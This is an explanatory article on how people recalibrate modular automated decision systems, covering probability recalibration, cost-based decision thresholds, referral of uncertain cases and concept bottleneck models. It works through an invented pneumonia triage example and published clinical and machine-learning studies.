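# How people recalibrate automated decision systems through their components

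## What a modular decision system is and what recalibration means

An automated decision system is software that uses information about a case to produce a decision, or a recommendation that people usually follow. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and hospitals use them to rank patients by urgency. People adjust these systems while they are in use, because the systems make mistakes and the circumstances they were designed for change. What people can adjust in a system depends largely on how its developers built it.

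Many systems are modular, meaning that they are built from components. Each component has its own input, output and task, and people can inspect or change it separately from the rest. An interface is the point where one component passes its output to the next. At least in principle, a person can read or replace that output there.

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector takes the picture and produces a list of words with scores, drawn from the 1,000 words most common in the training captions. A language model turns the words into 500 likely captions without access to the picture. A reranker then compares the captions with the picture and selects one. In one case the final caption mentioned a blender that was not in the photograph. The word had come from the detector's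 list, where it had a score of 0.57, and someone reading that list could have removed it before the language model received it.

Developers train an end-to-end system as a whole, from raw input to final decision, and prescribe no intermediate outputs. An end-to-end image captioner would go from pixels to a sentence, and training would adjust everything in between at once to make the sentence correct. Some designs fall between modular and end-to-end systems. For example, a concept bottleneck model is a network that must first predict named findings and then use them to predict the answer.

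An operator is the person who steps in, with authority to correct or change a system in use, such as a clinician, a remote assistant for driverless cars or a maintenance engineer. The extent of that authority varies a good deal. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses two roles from the European Union's AI Act. The provider develops a system and puts it on the market, while the deployer uses it under its own authority. A hospital that buys a risk model is a deployer. Its clinicians may be free to correct one patient's data but have no access to the formula, which the provider maintains.

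### Two conditions for changing a component's output

Nushi and colleagues had crowdworkers correct the captioning system's intermediate outputs by hand to find out which component most needed repair. Their method assumes that the system is modular, with clearly defined inputs and outputs for each component, and that people can interpret those inputs and outputs. The designer also has to specify which component passes its output to which, and these connections can branch but not form loops.

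If a component's outputs are defined, an operator can enter a new value, but the outputs must also be interpretable for the operator to have a reason to prefer one value over another. A system can easily have the first property without the second. For example, the captioning system's reranker relies partly on the similarity between a vector for the picture and a vector for the caption, each a long list of numbers computed by a network. Suppose the developers had made the network that computes the picture's vector a separate component. It would have a clear task and a fixed output format, and an engineer could test it alone or swap it for a better one. An operator could also overwrite the 212th number in its output, but would have no basis for choosing 0.4 over 0.1. Training shapes these numbers so that matching pictures and captions end up close together, but it doesn't tie any single number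 to something with a name.

Interpretability also comes in degrees. A person can say with confidence that a photograph contains no blender, but it is much harder to say what score a half-hidden blender should have received, even though the score appears beside the word. Volume also makes output harder to check. Each of the 500 captions is in ordinary English, but few people would read 500 of them for every picture, and Nushi and colleagues limited the checking to captions that the reranker placed in its top ten.

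For systems that fail the conditions as designed, they suggest redrawing the boundaries at points where one part actually depends on another's data and where people can analyse what passes between them. For the unreadable vector, this would mean treating the network and the comparison as one component and intervening on the ranked list of captions. The suggestion is sensible, but the paper's experiment covers only a system that already met the conditions, and in an end-to-end system the only readable boundary may be the final output. Meeting the conditions makes a correction possible but does not guarantee a better result, because the correction's effect depends on what the remaining components do with the corrected value.

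### Calibration, recalibration and the reach of a change

In statistics, calibration has a narrow meaning. A model is well calibrated if the risks it predicts closely match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of serious illness and 200 of them fall seriously ill, its estimate is right for that group. If 350 do, the estimate is too low. Calibration is measured over groups and guarantees little about individual predictions. If 12% of all patients fall seriously ill, a model that assigned every patient a 12% risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat first.

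Recalibration in the broad sense is any adjustment people make to a deployed system that brings its behaviour back in line with the facts or with their aims. A change in aims can require adjustment even if every probability the system's model produces is correct. For example, a hospital that loses a third of its beds may want to admit only patients at higher risk than before.

Adjustments differ in how many cases they affect and where in the system they are made. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) gives the example of a credit scoring system that classes an adult as ineligible because somebody entered the wrong age, an error that an employee might spot from the applicant's photograph. Suppose the age came from a component that reads application forms. The employee can correct the age and run the scoring again. This case-level correction changes one component's output and affects only the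 case at hand. The employee can also grant the credit directly, which is an override. It replaces the final decision and leaves every component as it was. If the applicant's income is also too low, the system will refuse the credit again after the correction, whereas the override grants it regardless.

Neither helps the next applicant. If the form reader regularly confuses day and year, someone has to repair it. Such a repair is a standing change, meaning a change to a component that affects all later cases. A good standing change makes many individual corrections unnecessary, but if the person making it gets it wrong, the mistake affects everyone who applies afterwards.

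Baum and Laux draw a similar distinction based on when people intervene. In their synchronous mode, a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews past decisions, for instance in weekly audits, and adjusts parameters or triggers retraining for future decisions. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits before the system operates and revises them based on experience. Only synchronous intervention can alter the current decision. A review that happens hours later is still synchronous if the decision has not yet taken effect, as when a hospital holds back a day's decisions until an evening review.

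In Baum and Laux's example of emergency braking, the car brakes too quickly for anyone to correct it in the moment, so people can only make standing changes beforehand, such as adjusting the sensitivity or the trigger distance. The scheme does not separate case-level corrections from overrides, because both are synchronous. It does give recalibration a sensible outer boundary, since Baum and Laux treat a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life as part of its design and not as corrective involvement.

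### Kinds of human involvement

The idea of a person adjusting an automatic process is older than machine learning. Rahwan traces it to supervisory control and quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which one or more operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer itself runs the control loop. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied the idea to remotely controlled undersea vehicles. The later phrase "human in the loop" is broader. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) includes people who clean and label training data, mostly before a system has made any decision that could need correcting.

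For systems in use, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a classification taken from the theory of computation. They model the system as an oracle machine, a program that at certain points obtains an answer from an outside source. Here the source is a person. A request for an answer counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave different sets of final outputs possible. The power to stop the program does not count. Three arrangements follow from this:

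- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it, and has no other influence.
- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, and there may be no limit fixed in advance.

Their example is a route planner. Under trivial monitoring, it presents one route, which the driver takes or ignores. Under endpoint action, it presents several, such as the fastest and the most economical, and the driver picks one. Under involved interaction, the driver types that she wants to visit her sibling. The program then asks a series of questions about timing, luggage and companions, each depending on her earlier answers, and may end up suggesting that she take the train.

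Chiodo and colleagues class the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018 as an example of trivial monitoring. The employee behind the wheel could brake or take over the steering. The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision and, over the next 4.1 seconds, labelled the person variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". The employee could not correct that label and was also looking down.

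The paper favours involved interaction because every real query gives people a readable glimpse of the computation and breaks one large black box into several smaller ones. The drawback it identifies is that the more often a person and a machine hand work back and forth, the harder it becomes to establish whose contribution caused a bad outcome. Both claims are theoretical, and the formalism leaves out fatigue and inattention, which the paper treats separately as ways in which such arrangements fail. The argument is hard to dispute on one practical point. People can manage twenty yes-or-no questions, but the single final choice that could in principle replace them would be among 2^20 options, more than a million.

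Correcting one component doesn't fit neatly into any of the three arrangements. The machine computes, a person replaces an intermediate value, and the machine finishes. Chiodo and colleagues mention this possibility, which they call "one round of ping-pong", but leave it for later work so that they can concentrate on the simplest and most complicated cases. It is arguably the most interesting case for modular systems, because the operator supplies only the knowledge that was wrong or missing.

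Baum and Laux would also classify some arrangements differently from Chiodo and colleagues. They call a person's role "constitutive" if the process cannot produce a decision without that person, and "corrective" if it can but the person is able to step in. Suppose an official must approve every decision and can only say yes or no. For Baum and Laux, this official is fully in the loop, because nothing happens without the signature. Under the definitions of Chiodo and colleagues, the same official is a trivial monitor, because the signature cannot change the content of the decision. Both descriptions are correct, and Baum and Laux themselves warn that someone who clicks "approve" without judgment provides no real oversight. For recalibration, it is more informative to ask, as Chiodo and colleagues do, what a person's answer can change.

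### An invented example: pneumonia triage

A small invented system makes these distinctions concrete. It helps a hospital decide which pneumonia patients to admit, and it has three components. A reader goes through the chest X-ray and the patient's chart and marks four findings as 1 (present) or 0 (absent): consolidation, which is a region of lung filled with fluid or pus; low oxygen; confusion; and asthma. A risk model turns the marks into p, the estimated probability that the illness will take a severe course:

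logit p = −3 + 1.5 × consolidation + 1.2 × low oxygen + 0.8 × confusion − 0.9 × asthma

Finally, a rule admits the patient when p is at least 0.20.

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Modellers use it because a weighted sum can be any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A logit x converts back to a probability through the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). Adding a weight w to the logit multiplies the odds by e^w, so low oxygen, with a weight of 1.2, multiplies them by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Asthma has a negative weight, so it lowers the estimated risk, which a clinician might reasonably find odd.

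For a patient whose only finding is low oxygen, the sum is −3 + 1.2 = −1.8, and p = 1 / (1 + e^1.8) = 0.142. This is below the threshold of 0.20, so the system does not admit the patient. The threshold corresponds to a logit of about −1.39, so the patient's sum is roughly 0.41 too low.

The system meets both of Nushi and colleagues' conditions. Each output has a defined form, and a clinician can check the four marks against the X-ray and the chart. If the reader instead passed on 500 unnamed numbers, the system would still have three components, but nobody could correct its findings. As it stands, people can step in at each component, for one patient or for all later ones:

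| Component | For this patient only | For all later patients |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Replace one of the four marks | Retrain or replace the reader |
| Risk model | Replace the value of p | Change a weight or the constant −3 |
| Admission rule | Override the decision | Move the threshold of 0.20 |

Which of these is appropriate depends on what the operator knows. A radiologist who sees consolidation that the reader missed has reason to change a mark. A doctor who knows that the patient takes drugs that suppress the immune system has no mark to correct, because none of the four findings covers this, and would have to raise p or override the decision. If the hospital's records show that patients whose only finding is low oxygen often return sicker, the risk model is probably wrong, and correcting individual cases would not fix it.

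## Adjusting probabilities and decision thresholds

In the pneumonia triage system, people can quickly change the constant −3 in the risk model or the admission threshold of 0.20. Either change affects every later patient, and either can lead the system to admit the patient whose only finding is low oxygen. But the two changes correct different faults, and a hospital that picks the wrong one will make mistakes with other patients. The hospital first has to find out whether the predicted risks are right.

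### Detecting miscalibration

To draw a calibration plot, an analyst sorts past patients by predicted risk and splits them into, say, ten groups. Each group becomes a point, with its average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share who fell seriously ill on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the model underestimates risk. Statisticians often draw a smooth curve instead, but a precise curve takes a lot of data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it.

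For smaller samples, they consider it defensible to estimate only two numbers, the calibration intercept and slope. Both come from regressing the actual outcomes on the logit of the predicted risk:

logit(actual risk) = α + β × logit p

The slope β should be 1. If it is lower, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. The intercept α should be 0, and analysts usually estimate it while holding the slope at 1. A negative intercept means the model overestimates risk on average.

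Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on patients from 18 European and American centres, 31% of whom had the disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the calibration intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the predicted risks were both too high and too extreme. The disease was more common in Innsbruck, at 44%, so anyone comparing only the two disease rates would have expected the model to underestimate risk there.

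Machine-learning researchers often use a single figure, the expected calibration error (ECE). Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, computed it for image and text classifiers by sorting predictions into 15 bins according to the network's confidence in its chosen class:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − average confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m and n is the total. If a network is right in 70% of the cases to which it assigns about 90% confidence, that bin has a gap of about 20 points, which the formula weights by the bin's share of all cases. Because the formula uses absolute gaps, an ECE of 6% doesn't show whether the probabilities are too high or too low, so an operator needs the plot, or the intercept and slope, to know which way to correct them.

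Two models can rank patients almost equally well and still select very different numbers for treatment at the same threshold. Ranking is usually measured by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of cardiovascular risk with almost identical AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. At the customary 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so the actual rate among patients it scored at 20% was lower.

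### Correcting the probabilities

The available corrections differ mainly in how many numbers the analyst has to estimate from local data.

| Correction | Formula | Numbers to estimate | Fault it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | logit p' = a + logit p | 1 | Risks too high or too low throughout |
| Temperature scaling | logit p' = (logit p) / T | 1 | Risks too extreme or too cautious |
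| Logistic recalibration | logit p' = a + b × logit p | 2 | Both of these |
| Refitting | New constant and weights | 5 in the triage model | Wrong weights for individual findings |

An intercept-only correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, e^a. Suppose the triage hospital finds that, across the whole range of predicted risks, the odds of a severe course are about 1.65 times as high as predicted. The natural logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the constant should rise from −3 to −2.5. For the low-oxygen patient, the sum rises from −1.8 to −1.3 and the estimated risk from 0.142 to 0.214. The new estimate is above the threshold of 0.20, so the system now admits the patient.

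Raising the weight of low oxygen from 1.2 to 1.7 would produce the same predicted risk, 0.214. This would be the right change if only patients with low oxygen were sicker than predicted, because raising the constant would correct their predicted risks but inflate everyone else's.

Logistic recalibration also stretches or compresses the predictions. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75%, and 10% becomes 25%. Machine-learning researchers call this method Platt scaling. It requires only past predictions and outcomes, so a hospital can apply it to a purchased model without access to the model's formula.

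Temperature scaling divides all of a network's logits by the same positive number, T. This leaves the largest logit largest, so the network's accuracy doesn't change. Guo and colleagues tested the method on a badly overconfident 110-layer network that sorted pictures into 100 classes, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. The network was probably overconfident because, once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident.

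That guarantee covers only decisions that follow the most probable class. With an admission threshold of 0.20, scaling with T = 2 changes the low-oxygen patient's logit from −1.8 to −0.9 and raises the risk from 0.142 to 0.289, so the patient is admitted. Temperature scaling also moves probabilities above and below 50% in opposite directions, so it can't lower all of them when a model overestimates risk throughout.

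Only refitting can change how much each finding counts relative to the others. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows this for a model that predicts the success of fertility treatment. Logistic recalibration multiplied every weight by about 0.74. Refitting reduced the weight for ICSI, in which a laboratory injects sperm directly into the egg, from 0.216 to almost zero. The weight for male infertility changed sign, from −0.101 to 0.051.

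### How much local data each correction needs

Refitting a model on little data can make it much worse. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) fitted a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant to data on American patients from 2007 to 2009, then simulated quarterly updates from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. They tested each updated model on the next quarter's patients.

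Re-estimating only the intercept gave a calibration slope of 0.758. Refitting all 15 parameters gave a slope of 0.021, so the predicted differences between patients had almost no relation to the actual ones. Correcting only the intercept improved the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, from 0.118 to 0.113, while refitting left it at 0.118. Refitting matched the simpler method's Brier score only when each update used eight quarters of data, or roughly 480 deaths. These figures come from one model with modest ranking ability, so they are not general minimums for how much data refitting needs.

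Guo and colleagues found the same problem in image classification. For a 100-class task, they tried a flexible correction that estimated about 10,000 numbers from 5,000 validation images. It raised the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 25.5%. Temperature scaling, which estimated one number from the same images, reduced the original 16.5% to 1.3%.

*Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) recommends using 6 to 12 months of an intensive care unit's own admissions for logistic recalibration. The number of deaths or other outcomes in that period matters more than its length. A small unit with few deaths may have to adjust only the intercept.

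Clinical statisticians usually begin with the smallest correction that might be enough. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes a closed testing procedure that some use to choose the correction. The procedure first tests whether a refitted model fits the local data significantly better than the original, and keeps the original if it does not. Otherwise, it compares the refitted model with the intercept-only correction and then with logistic recalibration, and stops at the first of these that fits about as well.

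The procedure is sensible, but it did not prevent overreaction in the lung-transplant data. With one quarter's data per update, it led to refitting in 5 of 12 updates, and the resulting slope was only 0.118. A significant improvement in one quarter's data often did not carry over to the next. For frequent updates on small samples, the simpler corrections have better support.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of errors

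A correct probability does not determine what to do. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive, here a needless admission, and C_FN the cost of a false negative, here a severe case sent home. Measure each against the right decision for the same patient. For a patient with risk p, admission has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and sending the patient home has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Admission is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

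(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN, which rearranges to p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed case is than a needless admission. A threshold of 0.20 is right if a missed case is four times as bad, because 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. If the hospital decides that a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. The low-oxygen patient's probability is still 0.142, which is now above the threshold, so the system admits the patient. The change to the constant had the same result, but it worked by raising the patient's probability instead of lowering the threshold.

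The two changes can lead to different decisions for the same patient. Someone with low oxygen, confusion and asthma has a sum of −1.9 and a risk of 0.130. Raising the constant by 0.5 brings the risk to 0.198, just below the 0.20 threshold, so the system sends the patient home. If the threshold is lowered to 0.10 instead, the system admits the patient.

Someone who raises the constant is claiming that patients fall seriously ill more often than the model predicted. Outcome records can refute that claim, so people with the records and the statistical training to analyse them should settle it. Lowering the threshold depends on a judgement about how bad one kind of error is compared with another. Outcome records cannot settle this, so the decision belongs to the clinicians and hospital managers who answer for the consequences, and to patients, who bear them. Statisticians can still help by showing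 how many errors of each kind each threshold would produce.

If a hospital raises the constant just because it wants to admit more people, doctors and patients will see overstated risks. A later recalibration will also undo the change, because the predicted risks will not match the actual outcomes.

Correcting the probabilities can also go wrong if nobody reconsiders the threshold. *Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* (2026) describes a model for depressive symptoms that greatly underestimated risk among 135 patients at a Chinese hospital. At the original cutoff of 0.117, it wrongly flagged half of the patients without such symptoms. After an intercept-only correction, the same cutoff flagged every patient. If someone had chosen 0.117 by weighing missed cases against false alarms, flagging everyone would be the right result in a group where 66% had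 symptoms. But if the cutoff was chosen only because it separated patients well on the uncorrected scale, it needed to be adjusted too.

A threshold that isn't based on the consequences of errors may not transfer between hospitals, even if the probabilities are right. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reports an alert threshold of 0.72 that maximised the F1 score, a measure combining the share of cases found with the share of alerts that are correct. In another group of patients, calibration and ranking were both intact, but almost nobody reached the threshold, and the F1 score was 0.078. The threshold that maximises F1 depends on how common the outcome is, whereas a threshold based on the consequences of errors changes only if those consequences do.

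Many hospitals start from a supplier's threshold. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* examined alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at two American county emergency departments in 2023. At the supplier's recommended score of 6, the alerts identified 14.7% of cases within a six-hour window, and 7.6% of alerts were correct. A hospital that keeps a supplier's threshold accepts a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms that its staff may never have discussed.

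Limited staff or beds can also determine the threshold. *Predicting HIV viral non-suppression in Uganda* (2026) considers clinics that can closely review only 5% of their patients. Reviewing the 5% with the highest predicted risk would reach more than 30% of those whose treatment was not suppressing the virus. A threshold t set this way still implies a cost ratio of (1 − t) / t. If a shortage of beds pushed the triage threshold up to 0.25, the hospital would be acting as though a missed case were three times as bad as a needless admission. Managers who find that ratio unacceptable could use it to argue for more beds.

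### Sending uncertain cases to a person

With a single threshold, the system decides every case. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes an alternative called active moderation, in which the system decides the clear cases and refers the uncertain ones to a person. With two thresholds, the triage system can send home patients below the lower one, admit those above the upper one, and refer those in between to a clinician.

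The same cost calculation gives the edges of the band. Let r be the cost of one review, and assume for now that the clinician always decides correctly. Sending a patient home without review is worthwhile only if p × C_FN is less than r, so the lower edge is r / C_FN. Admitting a patient without review is worthwhile only if (1 − p) × C_FP is less than r, so the upper edge is 1 − r / C_FP.

Suppose the model is well calibrated for 1,000 patients: 400 with no findings (risk 0.047), 200 with only low oxygen (0.142), 200 with only consolidation (0.182) and 200 with both (0.426). Suppose also that a needless admission counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 4.

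| Cost of one review | Band | Patients reviewed | Severe cases missed | Needless admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | None | 0 | 84 | 115 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 200 | 47 | 115 |
| 0.4 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 600 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.84 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first 200 reviews prevent 37 missed cases, while the last 400 of the 1,000 prevent only 19. Andersen and Maalej likewise warn that near-perfect performance requires considerable manual work. Real clinicians also tire and make mistakes, so the actual benefit would be smaller than the table shows.

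The system sends home the 19 patients missed with the band from 0.10 to 0.60 with apparent confidence. Nobody reviews these cases, so a new fault affecting such patients could persist for a long time. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that when a system clears X-rays on its own, radiologists could read a random sample of the cleared images. This adds some work but lets the hospital estimate the error rate among cases that nobody would otherwise review.

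### Revising a threshold after deployment

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from before and after a local revision. The researchers ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites of two screening services in late 2023 and early 2024. The system ran silently, so its results did not influence anyone's care. It would have recalled women for further tests if their cancer score reached a threshold, which the researchers had set for each service from historical data.

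In the first two weeks or so, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The researchers did not yet know which women had cancer, so they used the recall rate as a proxy. They wanted the system's recall rate to be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and the predicted rate of arbitration, in which a panel reviews a case, to stay below 2.5 times the human-only rate. After they raised the thresholds, the system recalled 6.7% of women at the first service and 10% at the second. The first readers now recalled 4.7% at both, so the system just met the recall target at the first service and missed it by more than three points at the second.

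Some of the change may have come from differences between the women screened in the two periods. The study found only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, too few to establish how many the higher thresholds would miss. The revision brought the workload closer to what the services could manage, but this does not show that the new thresholds balanced the errors correctly.

In a retrospective simulation with the system as second reader, Kelly and colleagues found that total reading time fell by 32.1%. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46.4%, but arbitration readings rose by 60.3%. At services where only some of the staff who read mammograms may also arbitrate, those people could end up with more work.

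Adapting a model to local data does not remove the need for local thresholds. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied the second version of Epic's sepsis model in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. Each system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, but the score at which it detected 60% of sepsis cases still ranged from 14 at one system to 37 at another. At those scores, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. Because all four systems had fine-tuned the model, the study can't show how much this helped.

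Calibration can also deteriorate after a successful start. *Validation is not enough* (2026) reports that calibration drift was consistently an early failure and recommends tracking the calibration slope or intercept over time. The intensive-care study that recommended 6 to 12 months of local data proposes checking calibration quarterly and running a new logistic recalibration whenever the figures leave a preset range. This routine seems reasonable as long as each check includes enough outcomes to distinguish drift from chance.

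### Errors that recalibration leaves in place

Intercept-only correction, temperature scaling and logistic recalibration with a positive b all keep patients in the same order. In the triage system, someone with only consolidation will always rank above someone with only low oxygen, whatever constant or threshold the hospital chooses. If that order is wrong, the hospital has to change the weights or the findings. In the sleep-apnoea study, the AUC was 0.809 before and after recalibration, even though the number of flagged patients changed completely.

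A model that is well calibrated overall can also overestimate risk for one group and underestimate it for another. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of serious illness. Among the 500 at one clinic, 30% fall seriously ill, and among the 500 at another, 10% do. The overall rate is 20%, which matches the prediction, so an intercept correction based on all the patients would change nothing. Separate calibration plots for each clinic would reveal the problem, and separate intercepts could correct it.

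Kelly and colleagues found such a difference between two models of mammography scanner. The system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from the newer scanner and 6.3% of those from the older one. Raising a single threshold for both scanners would reduce recalls on each but leave most of the difference. Checking subgroups requires a lot of data. The researchers estimate that comparing the system's sensitivity with that of human readers within a five-point margin would take 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

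A more awkward problem arises when the system's decisions change the outcomes. Suppose 21.4% of low-oxygen patients fall seriously ill if the hospital sends them home, but only 12% do if it admits and treats them. After the correction to the constant, the system admits them. The next year's records show 12%, and an analyst who refits the model on them concludes that it overestimated these patients' risk. The new estimate of 0.12 is below the threshold, so the system sends such patients home, and 21.4% of them fall seriously ill. The next refit raises the estimate, and the cycle repeats.

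Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) show mathematically, in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, that repeated naive updating can settle into such an alternation between two values, or converge on a score that predicts its own effect. Performance can worsen even as the method for fitting the model improves. To avoid this, analysts need to know which patients received treatment because of the score and estimate what would have happened without it. A silent trial like the one in London avoids the problem while it lasts, because the scores cannot affect treatment.

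Alerts can also distort the records in the other direction. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case it appears to have predicted. They found that sepsis rates at all four health systems remained consistent with earlier rates after the switch to the new model. This suggests that the switch itself had little effect on the records, but clinicians were already receiving alerts from the first version during the earlier period.

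## Correcting an intermediate finding in a single case

A new constant or threshold is the wrong remedy when the system has misread one patient's X-ray. Take the patient whose only mark is low oxygen, with p = 0.142. A radiologist looks at the X-ray and sees consolidation that the reader missed. She changes that mark from 0 to 1, and the risk model runs again:

logit p = −3 + 1.5 × 1 + 1.2 × 1 = −0.3, so p = 1 / (1 + e^0.3) = 0.426

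The estimate is now well above the threshold of 0.20, so the system admits the patient. The correction affects only this patient, whereas permanently removing a finding from the model would affect others too. If the radiologist had overridden the system's decision instead, she would have had to judge the overall risk herself.

An ordinary image network has no intermediate findings that a person can read and correct, so researchers have looked for ways to build them in or add them afterwards.

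### How a concept bottleneck model works

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revisits an older design that end-to-end networks had overtaken in accuracy. The model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into a list of concepts, c = g(x). A concept is an intermediate finding that people can understand, such as "bone spur present". The second, f, turns the concepts into the final answer, y = f(c). Since f receives only the concepts, the input can affect the answer only through them.

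After an operator corrects a concept, f recomputes the answer from the edited list. The concept doesn't have to cause the outcome. In Koh and colleagues' example, swelling may not cause arthritis but can still be good evidence of it.

Developers can turn an ordinary network into such a model by giving one of its layers exactly one unit per concept and penalising wrong concept values during training. They need training images that people have labelled with the concepts as well as the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

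- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from images, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

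When λ is close to zero, joint training becomes end-to-end training, and the concept values can stop matching the concepts they are named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which used the same two tasks as Koh and colleagues, acknowledges that its results depend heavily on this weight.

The training method also affects how well f handles a correction. Independent training fits f to true values, the kind an operator later supplies. Sequential and joint training fit f to g's outputs. If g usually gives a clear consolidation a score of 0.8, the weights in f are fitted to 0.8, and the radiologist's value of 1 may have rarely appeared in training.

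### Accuracy and gain per correction in the first experiments

Koh and colleagues tried the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and 11,788 photographs of birds. From each X-ray, the model predicted ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and then the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. From each photograph, it predicted 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and then one of 200 species. The X-ray errors below are root mean square errors (RMSE), in grades on the severity scale.

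| Model | X-ray error (RMSE) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network with concept labels but no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy by at least 2.4 percentage points on the birds but did not lower it on the X-rays. The last row is arguably the fairer comparison, because that network also learned from the concept labels. It did about as well as the best bottleneck models on X-rays and was 3.7 points more accurate on birds. But it predicts the concepts alongside the answer, so correcting them doesn't change the answer.

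The bottleneck did better when the backgrounds of the images changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species appeared against one kind in training and another in testing. The end-to-end network then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. All of these comparisons used image networks from the mid-2010s, so they can't show how a bottleneck would compare with current models.

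To measure how much corrections help, a program replaced predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, well below every figure in the table. The independently trained model was slightly worse than the others before any correction but the best once the program had replaced all ten.

Identifying birds took more corrections. Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and accuracy rose substantially only after they had corrected several such groups. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Singhi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a standard bottleneck model needed 13 corrections per photograph to go from about 68% to 90% accuracy, or about 1.7 percentage points per correction.

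That gain depends partly on how weak the model was initially. Koh and colleagues trained a bird model sequentially and got 75.7% accuracy. In a later comparison, *Learning to Receive Help* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues, 2023) reported only 53.4% for the same method.

The bird data also make corrections look better than they would be in the field. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so a simulated correction enters the species' typical attribute even if the bird in the picture looks different. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) give the black tern as an example in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, but some have white. Someone who correctly enters "white" for one of these can push the model towards the wrong species, because the training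 labels gave every black tern black underparts.

### Choosing which finding to check

A clinician can check four marks, but few people would check 112 attributes for every photograph. The simplest informed rule is to start with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. When Shin and colleagues compared this rule with random order on the bird photographs, halving the error took 12 corrections with the rule and 43 in random order.

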